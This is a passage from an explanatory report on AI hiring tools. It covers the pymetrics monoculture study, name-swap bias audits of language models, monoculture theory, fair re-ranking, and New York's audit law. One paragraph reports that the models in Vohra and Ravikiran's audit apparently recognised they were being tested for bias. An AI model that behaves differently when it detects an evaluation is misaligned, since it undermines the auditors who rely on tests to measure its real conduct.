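where p is the chance that an application succeeds, Δ is how far the job exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile, and σ reflects how much personal tastes vary. The formula favours jobs that the user would like and could also get. Systems that came close to it attracted many more clicks and applications than the employment service's existing ones.

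But p in this model is fixed for each user and vacancy. It doesn't fall when the system shows the same vacancy to a thousand other people, so the ranking could produce the Danish problem if everyone used it. Bied and colleagues designed their experiments to compare algorithms and did not try to measure large-scale effects. They say there is limited evidence that any such system improves labour markets at scale.

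Employers can also crowd each other if many of them use the same vendor's ranking, since they may all make offers to the same few applicants and wait for refusals. A platform that recommends workers could count the invitations each worker has already received and suggest someone else when a worker has too many. oDesk's availability score did not account for how many other employers were shown the same six workers.

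### From Craigslist to broadband

In an early test of whether online job advertising helps the whole labour market, Kroft and Pope (2014), in *Does Online Search Crowd Out Traditional Search and Improve Matching Efficiency?*, studied Craigslist, a classified advertising website that opened in different American cities at different times. They found that it reduced newspaper job advertising and the share of rental homes standing empty, but had no effect on the unemployment rate, which one might expect to fall if better ways of searching helped the whole market. Craigslist may have done little more than replace newspapers and other job boards. A flat is also easier to assess from an advertisement than an employee is from a résumé, so cheaper advertising may remove more of the difficulty of renting than of hiring.

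Broadband had more favourable effects. Norway extended it to different municipalities at different times because public funding was limited, and *The Internet, Search Frictions and Aggregate Unemployment* (Bhuller, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) used the delays to estimate its effects. The average duration of vacancies fell by 9%, and employers had 13% fewer failed attempts to hire. Unemployed people became 2.4% more likely to find work, and their starting wages rose by 6%. People who already had jobs did not change employer more often.

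In the matching function, a rise in efficiency alone should raise vacancies' chances of being filled and jobseekers' chances of finding work by the same percentage. A 9% fall in duration means a vacancy's monthly chance of being filled rose by about 10%, yet jobseekers' chances rose by only 2.4%. The two figures are consistent if vacancies per jobseeker also fell by about 7%. With α at 0.5, as in the earlier example of a town, matching efficiency would then have risen by about 6%. This calculation is rough because many vacancies go to people who already have jobs.

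Using a more detailed model, Bhuller and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement to better matching and little to cheaper searching. The model implies that broadband lowered long-run unemployment by as much as 14%, for example from a rate of 4% to about 3.4%. This estimate depends on the model, whereas the changes in vacancy duration and job finding come more directly from the data.

Unemployment could also stay the same even if matching improves. Bhuller and colleagues cite a theory by Martellini and Menzio in which people become choosier when jobs are easier to find. Better technology then improves the quality of matches without increasing their number. The Norwegian results partly fit this theory, since new jobs paid more and were more likely to last over a year. Judging hiring software only by the unemployment rate could therefore miss an improvement in match quality.

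None of these studies isolates the effect of AI screening. Broadband helped jobseekers find advertisements and helped employers reach more people, neither of which a résumé ranker does, and it changed much else about how firms work. The closest evidence is from Cowgill's trial, where the additional candidates selected by the algorithm were less likely to mention competing offers. This suggests that the company was hiring some people whom its rivals had also overlooked, but Cowgill did not track those rivals.

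The question can't be answered from the latest national figures either. Official US figures for October 2026 show about 0.7 hires per opening, but that ratio depends on how urgently employers want to hire as well as on how well they screen. If AI screening made matching 5% more efficient for employers responsible for a fifth of all hiring, and displaced nobody, national matching efficiency would rise by about 1%. The errors in the usual matching function are far larger than that, so the rise would be hard to detect. It would also be hard to attribute to screening, because applicants began using ChatGPT in the same years that employers adopted these tools.

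A vendor could provide much better evidence by introducing a new ranking tool in randomly chosen cities first. Researchers would then compare unemployment across the cities, along with total hires and the duration of vacancies at all employers, including those that do not use the tool.

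## Who is screened out: group differences and repeated rejection

Screening software can change who gets hired without changing the number of hires. It may pass fewer applicants from one racial group than from another, or reject the same person at one employer after another. Outsiders could rarely measure either effect until one vendor gave researchers its records of more than four million applications.

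### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a screening stage. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate among the groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If 60% of White applicants pass a test and 45% of Black applicants do, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. US enforcement guidelines, as HR Dive summarises them, treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact.

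Adverse impact requires both a low ratio of pass rates and a statistically significant gap between them. If seven of ten applicants pass in one group and five of ten in the other, the ratio is 0.71, but chance could easily produce that gap, so it doesn't count as adverse impact. With 5,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 60% and 55%, the gap is far too large to put down to chance, but the ratio of 0.92 is too high to count.

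The rule is only a rough indicator of unfairness. It ignores qualifications, so a ratio of 0.7 may come from a biased tool, from real differences between the applicants, or from both. It can also miss large gaps in rejection rates at stages that most people pass. If 96% of one group and 80% of another pass, the ratio is 0.83, although the tool rejects the second group five times as often. Small gaps also compound from one tool to the next, so a hiring process can fail the rule even if every tool in it passes.

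The result can also depend on which applicants an auditor counts together. Suppose the wholesaler uses one vendor's software for a warehouse job and an accounts job:

| Job | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 (White) |
| Accounts | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71 (Black) |
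| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |

Pooling pass rates across jobs can hide adverse impact when each job disadvantages a different group. It can also produce a gap that no individual job has. If a warehouse job passes 80% of every group and an accounts job passes 20%, a group that applies mostly for the accounts job will have a low overall pass rate, even though each job passes every group at the same rate.

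### Four million applications and a set of games

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor pymetrics screened every application with its game-based tests. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

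Applicants played 12 or 16 short games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the study treats anyone who scored above 0.5 as recommended. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Employers made the final decisions, but a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues assume that people without a recommendation had little chance.

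When they pooled all the applications, the lowest impact ratio was 0.90, for Black applicants. That agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers, who found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and the separate results look different:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
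|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746, and is corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, the figures are 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

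Comparing each group with the best-performing group makes gaps look somewhat larger than they are, because the top group in any one position may have come first by chance. But chance would also produce adverse impact against White applicants, and only four positions show adverse impact against them. Positions with adverse impact attract more applications than most, partly because a test detects a given gap more easily in a large pool.

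If Black and Asian applicants for these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. That is about one in 13 of all applications from Black applicants and one in 27 from Asian applicants. Differences between men and women were much rarer, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

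The models never received an applicant's name, photograph or race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. In Smith's interview with the researchers, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people inflate balloons that may pop, and people near the poverty line may have learned to be more careful than those who have never gone hungry. The models also learn from each client's existing staff, who may not be diverse. The study could not test either explanation.

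Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, goes beyond the data in concluding that these tools "increase racial bias". The study has no data on whom the employers would have chosen without pymetrics, and Bana tells Smith that it contains no causal evidence. The summary also gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to positions with adverse impact against them, but that is the share of applications; the share of applicants is 30.7%. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026).

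About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the number of people affected is almost certainly higher than the study's count. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States. Only 16% listed it as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London, so US law would not cover some of these jobs. The study did not measure job performance, so it can't show whether the models picked good workers, or whether another test could have picked equally good ones with smaller gaps.

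### Rejected by everyone

Suppose Joan Pratt sends her two-column résumé to five employers. If they all use the parser that mixed up her dates, all five reject her because of the same mistake. If the employers instead used five unrelated parsers, each misreading a random 15% of résumés, fewer than one résumé in 10,000 would be misread by all five. With a single shared parser that has the same error rate, 15% of résumés would be misread at every employer.

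Systemic rejection, which means being rejected by every employer to which one applied, is a worry when employers share all or part of a screening algorithm. Researchers call this sharing algorithmic monoculture. When someone applied to two pymetrics clients, different models usually scored the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for up to 330 days. Lichtenberg's statement that such an applicant is "getting the same score, twice" is literally true only where both clients use the same model. The study found 42 models that more than one company used, but few people applied to two companies with the same one.

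If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants at random, the chance of failing at all k positions would be

0.418^k

which is about 3% for four positions. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four, 10% failed at all of them. For ten positions the formula gives 0.02%, and the study observed 4%, although only 522 people applied to that many, so the 4% represents about 21 of them.

The formula exaggerates the contrast because positions differ in how selective they are. If half of all applicants apply to four positions that each reject 60%, and the other half to four that each reject 23.6%, the average rejection rate is still 41.8%, but 6.6% of people are rejected by all four even when every decision is independent. Bommasani and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the baseline from the rejection rates of the particular positions each person applied to. The observed rates of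 rejection from every position were still higher than this baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain.

Some of the remaining excess may come from who keeps applying. People usually stop once they get a job, so a group defined by its many applications contains too many people who were being rejected. Applicants also differ in ways that any competent employer would notice. If a quarter of them had a 78% chance of rejection at each position and the rest had a 30% chance, about 10% of all applicants would be rejected all four times they applied, even if the employers shared no software. The study has no outside measure of how good the applicants were, so it cannot show whether repeated rejections were mistakes or correct judgements.

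A simulation removes the first of these problems. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models, though a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter. For each person, the researchers then drew models at random from only those that had screened people with overlapping applications. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. That difference can't be explained by people applying more because they keep failing.

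For a comparison with ordinary hiring, the study used an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The results were close to what would be expected if companies made their decisions independently. Among fictitious applicants with four applications, 29% heard from no company, compared with a predicted 33%. Among those with ten, 3% heard from none, compared with a predicted 6%. No difference between the actual and predicted results across the whole dataset was larger than expected from chance.

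Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra repetition may be a feature of centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the employers in the study by Kline and colleagues had little to agree about. The résumés were designed to be equally attractive, and the "same applicant" at two companies shares a name and a few personal details but not an identical résumé. Real applicants have lasting strengths and weaknesses, and human recruiters would presumably agree about some of those too. Some of the 108 companies probably also used screening software, from various vendors. A better comparison would follow the same real people through employers that share a vendor and employers that do not.

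### What people do with identical résumés

The pymetrics data show different outcomes across groups, but members of those groups may have played the games differently. Correspondence studies isolate the response to a name by sending employers equivalent applications under different names. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known one in Boston and Chicago, where White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones (cited in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). The gap was about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. In the much larger experiment by Kline and colleagues, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 points, from roughly 25%.

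These gaps correspond to impact ratios of about 0.67 and 0.92. The second would pass the four-fifths rule, although the applicants were equally qualified by design. Employers again varied around the average, and Kline and colleagues concluded that about 7% of the jobs discriminated against Black names. Comparing that figure with pymetrics's 10.6% does not show that people are fairer than software, because only the 7% figure holds qualifications constant.

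*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 140 experiments in 30 countries in which ethnic discrimination was widespread and changed little over time. It also cites a meta-analysis that found at least as much discrimination against applicants who were disabled, older or less attractive. Software that did not discriminate against any of these groups would improve on many recruiters, and one attraction of language models is that anyone can test them for such discrimination.

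### Changing the name a language model sees

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models using a version of the Kline experiment. They gave each model a job title, company, location and applicant profile, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview. They then compared answers for pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, using 24,024 pairs per model for race and twice as many for gender.

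With GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, the two answers differed in only 5.8% of the race pairs. In 953 pairs the White name alone got a "yes", and in 443 the Black name alone did. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by 24,024, gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names, close to what Kline and colleagues found among employers. None of the later models significantly favoured White names or men, and several leaned the other way:

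| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The small model Llama-3.1-8B showed the largest racial gap in favour of Black names, at 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to remove bias through training first overcorrected and then settled near neutral. That is plausible, but the early end of the trend consists of a single model, and nobody outside the companies can check which part of the training caused the change.

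Other audits of selection also tend to find a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of the Japanese context, cites two examples. In Rozado's test of 22 models and 70 professions, nearly all the models preferred female candidates. In the JobFair benchmark, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. Results for race are less consistent. Keita and colleagues' review includes one study in which models favoured White over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails, and another in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher marks and Black men lower ones.

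The gender difference reverses in salary estimates, which favour men. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying gender and ethnic background but not work history, education or skills. Five models, mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version. The average estimate was higher for men in every comparison, by between 1% and 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was $899. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women and rate them as qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. An employer that audited only its shortlist would miss the difference in recommended pay.

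Some of the salary gap is a response to the résumés' wording rather than to gender itself. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, the women's résumés used phrases such as "people manager" and the men's used phrases such as "technical lead", to imitate how people often describe men and women. When both versions had the same wording, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in three of four models instructed to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four instructed to act as a senior expert. Where that effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

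*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the most careful test of recent models, found almost no effect of race. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated, shortlisted or ranked applicants who differed only in name. Black names changed the shortlisting rate by −0.2 percentage points on a base of 56%, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.2. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which also covered lending and medical triage, remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first out of four improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any effect measured for race.

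The models may have detected that they were being tested. They always declared a tie between four identical applications under different names, and 89% of their answers to a later question about the request's purpose called it a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed the names among applications of differing quality, which only 2% of the unprompted answers identified as a test. The models showed no detectable racial preference there either. However, the hiring tests used only 12 basic profiles and short, plain instructions. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic context led to gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A 12-point gap would break the four-fifths rule whenever the favoured group's rate was below 60%.

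An employer should therefore test its own model with its own instructions, shuffling the order of applicants. Swapping names in such a test detects only bias in response to names. The pymetrics models would pass any name-swap test because they are not given names, yet 82 pymetrics positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Even when names have no effect on a language model's choices, it can still favour schools, phrases or unbroken careers that are more common in one group than another. To find those differences, employers need to compare the selection rates of real applicants across groups.

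### Why a better shared ranking can select worse people

Monoculture may harm employers as well as applicants, even when the algorithm works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that firms can each be right to adopt the same, more accurate algorithm, yet collectively hire worse candidates than if they had all kept their own recruiters.

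In their model, two firms each want one person from the same pool and agree on what each applicant would be worth, but neither can observe it. Each firm ranks the applicants, either with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available. In one version of the model, the probability of any particular ranking is

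φ^(−d) / Z

where d is the number of pairs of applicants in the wrong order, φ measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the wholesaler and the garage both want a bookkeeper, and the three applicants would be worth $10,000, $5,000 and nothing to either firm. Each firm's recruiter has a φ of 2 and gets the whole order right 38% of the time. The algorithm has a φ of 2.15 and gets it right 41% of the time. Working through all the possible rankings gives the average value of a firm's hire:

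| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | $6,207 | $6,152 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $6,360 | $6,165 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get $6,165. They would have got $6,207 if both had stayed with their recruiters.

The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from $7,143 to $7,330. But the second firm must take the next name on the same list, who is worth $5,000 on average. A second recruiter would have assessed the remaining two applicants afresh and might have spotted a strong one whom the first recruiter had ranked last, which raises the average value of that hire to $5,272. The $272 gained from a second opinion is more than the $187 gained from the algorithm's greater accuracy.

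The loss in this example is 0.7%, and a slightly better algorithm turns it into a gain. When φ is 2.3, the algorithm gets the whole order right 43% of the time, and both firms do better by sharing it, averaging $6,249. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small, at about 4% in one case and average values of 0.551 against 0.552 in another with three firms. Under a different standard assumption about ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Nobody has measured which assumption fits real recruiters, so the theorem shows only that the harm to employers is possible.

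Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the people they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources. (Robert Kleinberg is not Jon Kleinberg, the co-author of the 2021 paper.) The proof considers two cases. If at least half of the best arrangement's value lies in people whom other firms have already hired under selfish choice, that value is not lost. Otherwise, at least half lies in people who are still available, and firms would have switched sources to hire them if that got them better hires.

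The paper describes this result as reassuring, and it does rule out a collapse, but an employer would take little comfort from a guarantee of only half. The true loss may be anywhere from nothing to half. The result also assumes that no applicant has negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two people in the right order than the wrong one. If an algorithm systematically underrates some good applicants, the guarantee weakens, and with enough bias it disappears.

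### Who is left without an offer

Independent judgements become much more valuable when there are many employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which every firm has a noisy estimate of each applicant's worth and applicants choose among their offers. When the estimates are independent, an applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly enough. With enough firms, a strong applicant almost always finds one, while competition for jobs raises the standard so far that a weak applicant almost never does. The people hired across the market are therefore nearly the best available, even though each firm judges badly. This result depends on wild overestimates being rare, because otherwise a weak applicant has a good chance of getting one from some firm.

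When firms share one estimate of each applicant, an applicant has only one chance, so some strong applicants get no job and some weaker ones are hired instead. The number of people without a job is the same as when firms make separate estimates, because the number of openings is fixed. Peng and Garg conclude that this monoculture changes who suffers systemic rejection without making it more common. It also helps successful applicants, since anyone accepted by one firm is accepted by all of them and can take their favourite job, and it reduces the advantage of people who are able to send dozens of applications.

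This does not contradict the pymetrics results, which cover one vendor's recommendations and not whether people eventually found work. But it means that higher rates of total rejection among a vendor's applicants need not raise unemployment. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical assessment, also doubts that monoculture increases exclusion and considers the loss of independent information a stronger objection. It still matters to the person excluded whether the cause was a real weakness or an error that every employer copied. Peng and Garg also leave out racial and other biases, which a shared algorithm could spread across an industry.

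*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* finds that when employers share a ranking, total welfare can improve greatly if they take account of one another instead of all pursuing the top candidates. A small firm might do better to approach the twentieth-ranked candidate than the first, who will probably have several offers.

Peng and Garg assume that every opening gets filled, but in Horton's model employers give up when the people they assess are unsuitable, so shared mistakes could also lower the fill rate. If a town has six suitable bookkeepers and every employer's software hides the same two, no employer will interview those two. If the employers' software made different mistakes, at least one employer would see each of the six. Shared mistakes are unlikely to leave jobs empty at pymetrics's clients, where a typical position still had about 1,400 recommended applicants, but they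 could do so where only a few people can do the job.

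## Protecting applicants and what it costs in efficiency

If every employer's software screens out the same suitable bookkeeper, a safeguard that gets her considered helps the employers as well as her. Other safeguards make employers interview people they would otherwise have ranked lower, or pay for auditors and lawyers. The loss of efficiency therefore depends largely on how accurate the original ranking was, which employers seldom know.

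### Re-ranking a list

One remedy leaves the scores alone and changes the order in which recruiters see people. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how LinkedIn did this in Recruiter, its tool for searching members' profiles. For each search, the system finds everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria and works out what share of them are women and what share are men. It then tries to give each gender about that share of the top k results, for every value of k:

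⌊p · k⌋ ≤ number from the group in the top k ≤ ⌈p · k⌉

Here p is the group's share of the people who match the search, and the brackets mean rounding down and up. If 40% of the matches are women, the top five should include two women and the top ten should include four.

The algorithm fills the list from the top. At each position, it checks whether any group would fall below its minimum, and if so it takes the highest-scoring remaining person from a group that is short. Otherwise it takes the highest scorer from any group that has not reached its maximum. Suppose the wholesaler's search for an accounts clerk finds six men and four women:

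| Position | Ranked by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 (man) | 92 (man) |
| 2 | 90 (man) | 90 (man) |
| 3 | 87 (man) | 84 (woman) |
| 4 | 85 (man) | 87 (man) |
| 5 | 84 (woman) | 82 (woman) |
| 6 | 82 (woman) | 85 (man) |
| 7 | 78 (man) | 78 (man) |
| 8 | 75 (woman) | 75 (woman) |
| 9 | 70 (man) | 70 (man) |
| 10 | 66 (woman) | 66 (woman) |

The minimum number of women rises from zero to one at the third position, so the woman who scored 84 moves ahead of the man who scored 87. If the wholesaler interviews the top five, it interviews a woman who scored 82 instead of a man who scored 85, and the average score falls from 87.6 to 87.0. If it interviews only three people, the average falls by one point, and if it interviews all ten, the average stays the same. The loss grows with the gap between the groups. If every woman had scored ten points lower, the average for the top five would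 have fallen by 3.4 points.

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 by giving re-ranked results to a random half of its Recruiter users, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the less well represented gender's typical share rose from about 77% to about 99% of its target. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted both stayed within 1% of their previous levels. LinkedIn then extended the method to all users.

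The test is good evidence that re-ranking did not discourage recruiters from messaging candidates. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because a message is an early step and the test did not track whether candidates were hired. The message totals also do not show whether women received more messages.

Geyik and colleagues corrected the list instead of the model because the same re-ranker works with any model and can run after other rules have changed the list, such as one that removes people who already work for the recruiter's firm. However, with four or more groups, such as combinations of gender and age, several groups can need a candidate at the same position to meet their minimums, and the simple algorithm may miss one. Versions that look further ahead avoid this but lower the average score a little more.

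Re-ranking also cannot correct an imbalance introduced by the earlier search. If the recruiter excludes anyone with a career gap and this removes more women than men, the women's target share falls and the re-ranked list reproduces the imbalance. *How Fair is Fairness-aware Representative Ranking and Methods for Fair Ranking* (2021) argues that proportional lists are not enough to make a ranking fair. One reason to agree is that men can take the first two places in every search of this kind, as the table shows, and recruiters look most at the top of a list.

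FA*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and Bonchi, 2017), an earlier method, allows for more chance variation. It changes a ranking only when a group's share of the top results is statistically significantly below a set minimum. If 40% of a large pool are women, a random list would start with four men about 13% of the time. With a significance threshold of 10%, the method would therefore leave the wholesaler's original list unchanged. On short lists, it reduces efficiency less than LinkedIn's rule because it changes the ranking less.

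### Fairness limits in training

Designers can also build the limit into the model. In a simple version, training looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × gap in selection rates

where λ sets how much the gap matters. If λ is zero, the model ignores the gap. As λ rises, the model puts less weight on facts that separate the groups without predicting much, such as an unbroken career. The finished software scores everyone by the same formula and does not need to know an applicant's group.

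A hiring model constrained in training to avoid adverse impact can still produce it in use. Bommasani and colleagues cite a pymetrics-funded study in which outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that training had constrained all seven in this way. Yet some pymetrics positions still showed adverse impact, possibly because the real applicants differed from the people whose data the designers used to set the constraint. Employers therefore need to keep checking selection rates after they start using a model.

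Whether such limits reduce efficiency depends on how accurate the scores are. Suppose an employer has 20 interview places, the ranking gives 14 to men and 6 to women, and a limit requires ten each. Four men with a predicted 30% chance of passing the interview then give way to four women with a predicted 24% chance. If the predictions are right, the employer can expect 4 × 0.06 = 0.24 fewer successful interviews, or about one fewer for every four such rounds of interviews. When scores are accurate, replacing anyone in the top 20 with a lower-scored applicant reduces the expected number of successes. The loss is small when the limit changes only a few places, because the people swapped have nearly equal scores.

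If the model's scores for these women are too low, perhaps because the firm has hired few like them, and their true chance is 34%, the same swap gains 0.16 successful interviews. The employer's software would still report a loss because it uses the mistaken scores to calculate the result. The 0.6-point fall in the re-ranking example may be wrong for the same reason. The exploration bonus of Li and colleagues is one way to find out whether the fall is real.

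US law restricts the most direct methods. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different pass marks, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that re-ranked test results by race would be taking a serious legal risk. LinkedIn's method reorders search results, which may not count as test scores. A single formula that treats everyone alike is easier to defend, but the legal boundary is unclear in both cases.

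Missing demographic data is another obstacle, because a vendor can't give a group its share of a list without knowing which applicants belong to that group. Pymetrics's clients decide whether it may collect this data, and its records lack the race of most applicants.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Vendors often cite human review as the main protection. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. Human review protects applicants only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong.

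Wilson and colleagues' experiment with simulated AI suggests that people often don't correct biased AI recommendations. Participants chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. With no AI, or with neutral AI, they picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates, according to a summary by the University of Washington (2025). When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* presents this upper limit as a general rate. Wilson told HR Dive that, unless the bias was obvious, "people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

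In a larger experiment, review by professionals also did not prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who work in personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice about 55% of the time in both cases. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias by nationality.

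Evidence from Denmark's largest job portal is more favourable. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares the gender balance of the candidates the software recommended with that of the candidates recruiters then viewed and contacted. On a measure where higher is fairer, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score was 0.791 after recruiters reviewed the recommendations and 0.813 when they searched by hand. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations before searching also ended up with a fairer set of candidates than those who skipped them, although the two groups of recruiters may have differed in other ways.

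The Danish recruiters could look for people the software had not suggested, which may be why they did better than participants who had to choose from the candidates on the screen. If so, a useful review should include some of the applicants the software rejected.

Checking rejected applicants need not take long. If software rejects 100 of the wholesaler's 150 applicants, a recruiter who spends 31 seconds on each résumé can read those 100 in 52 minutes. A typical pymetrics position had about 1,000 applications without a recommendation, which would take nearly nine hours to read at the same pace. Reading a random sample of 100 would be enough to expose a serious problem. If 5% of the rejected applicants were suitable and the recruiter could recognise them, the chance of finding none in the sample would be less than 1%.

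Applicants can check some things more easily than recruiters can. If the wholesaler's system had shown Joan Pratt the parsed record before applying its filter, she could have corrected her dates in a minute. The wholesaler would have gained a qualified applicant and might have filled the job, with almost no loss of efficiency.

### Audits and notices in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on disclosure to regulate software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

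The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. It also does not require tests for age or disability, so even a careful audit could miss the kind of age discrimination alleged in the claim against Workday.

Another weakness is that the city's rules sometimes let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. This helps when one employer has too few applicants to test, but the pooled ratio can look acceptable even when individual jobs show adverse impact, as in the pymetrics data.

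Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to fall under the rules. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

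The city has done little to find out. In a December 2025 audit of enforcement, New York's state comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the responsible city department had already reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, and the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the law provides for penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could therefore owe up to $150,000. But if it has only a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is at most $1,500, which is probably less than the price of an audit.

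Besides creating paperwork, notices can reduce interest in a job. In Bana and Boudreau's experiment, telling students that an AI had matched them with a job reduced their clicks by about a quarter. The New York notice concerns screening rather than invitations, so its effect may differ. A notice might also help some applicants. For example, someone with a disability that affects how they play an assessment game could ask for another kind of assessment.

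### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits can make employers and vendors pay for discrimination, which gives them a reason to prevent it. A closely watched US case is Mobley v. Workday, in the federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used Workday's software. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could have indicated his race.

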